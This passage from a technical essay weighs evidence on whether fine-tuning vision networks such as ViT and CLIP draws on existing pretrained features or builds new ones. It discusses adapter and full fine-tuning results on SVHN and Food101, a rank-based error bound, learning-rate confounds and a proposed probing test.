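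The design makes that answer more likely, though, because the autoencoder learned its dictionary from CLIP before the tuning and has no entry for a feature that only the tuned network computes. Such a feature would appear as reconstruction error or as a mixture of old entries. The result also may not extend to full fine-tuning, since prompt tuning trains only a few tokens. Perception Encoder provides better evidence that tuning draws on existing features, because its alignment tuning improved grounding at the last layer without any grounding examples.

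The features already in a pretrained network do not easily explain the results on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. In Khazem's experiments with a ViT-S, a linear classifier on the frozen network got 54.5%, adapters 96.2% and full fine-tuning 97.4%. Most of that gap could arise because a linear classifier misses information that the frozen features contain. But the best of the stronger classifiers that Ciernik and colleagues tried on frozen networks averaged only about 86% on SVHN. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks, but a shortfall of about ten points suggests that training the network produces something that attention over frozen tokens cannot extract. Alignment tuning on text questions also suggests this, since it beat every layer of the original Perception Encoder.

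Khazem also claims that some tasks require "rewriting, rather than merely recombining, pretrained features", and names SVHN and Food101 (photographs of dishes). The evidence is that full fine-tuning beat the adapters on these two datasets by 1.2 to 4.6 points in the two smaller networks. The gap could also arise because the adapters had too few parameters. It was smaller in the wider of the two networks, and raising the rank from 16 to 64 closed about half of it for SVHN on ViT-S. Even an adapter that succeeds may be computing new features, since it contains a nonlinear function and changes the input to every later block.

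The theory in *AdapterTune* cannot separate the two cases either. It treats the change that fine-tuning makes to a block's output as a matrix $\Delta$ with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, and bounds the expected squared error of the best rank-$r$ adapter by

$$B^2 \sum_{i > r} \sigma_i^2,$$

where $B$ is the largest length a token can have. This predicts that accuracy gains shrink as rank grows, and they did. But a matrix applied to a block's output only recombines what the block already holds, whatever its rank, so a high-rank change is not the same thing as a new feature.

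In Khazem's comparisons, adapters beat full fine-tuning in 10 of 15 pairs of dataset and network, but both methods used a learning rate of 0.001. Steitz and Roth used a lower rate of 0.0001 for full fine-tuning because it worked better. With Khazem's setting, a fully fine-tuned ViT-B scored 86.6% on Pets, while training only the classifier gave 93.3%. Full fine-tuning had evidently damaged good features there, so these full fine-tuning scores are a poor guide to what new features could add.

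The opposite view, that fine-tuning builds new features, could explain almost any gain, since a network with millions of trainable weights can learn a great deal. The proof for two-layer networks mentioned earlier shows that fine-tuning can add a feature while keeping the old ones. But this view does not predict that so little change is often enough, as when retraining a few weights on a few images worked for corrupted CIFAR-10, or when grounding improved without grounding examples.

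For corrupted images, both descriptions are correct at different depths. In the two-layer example, $BA^{-1}$ is a new set of filters that the pretrained network lacked, and everything after it is the old computation. The robots' bottom adapters may work the same way. Whether fine-tuning "created a feature" therefore depends on the layer, and also on the reader, since every feature is a function of the pixels. One test would be to record a fine-tuned network's activations at a given layer, then train a reader of fixed strength to predict them from all the layers of the frozen network, using images neither network had seen. Whatever the reader failed to predict would be new relative to that reader, and probes on that remainder would show whether the task depends on it.
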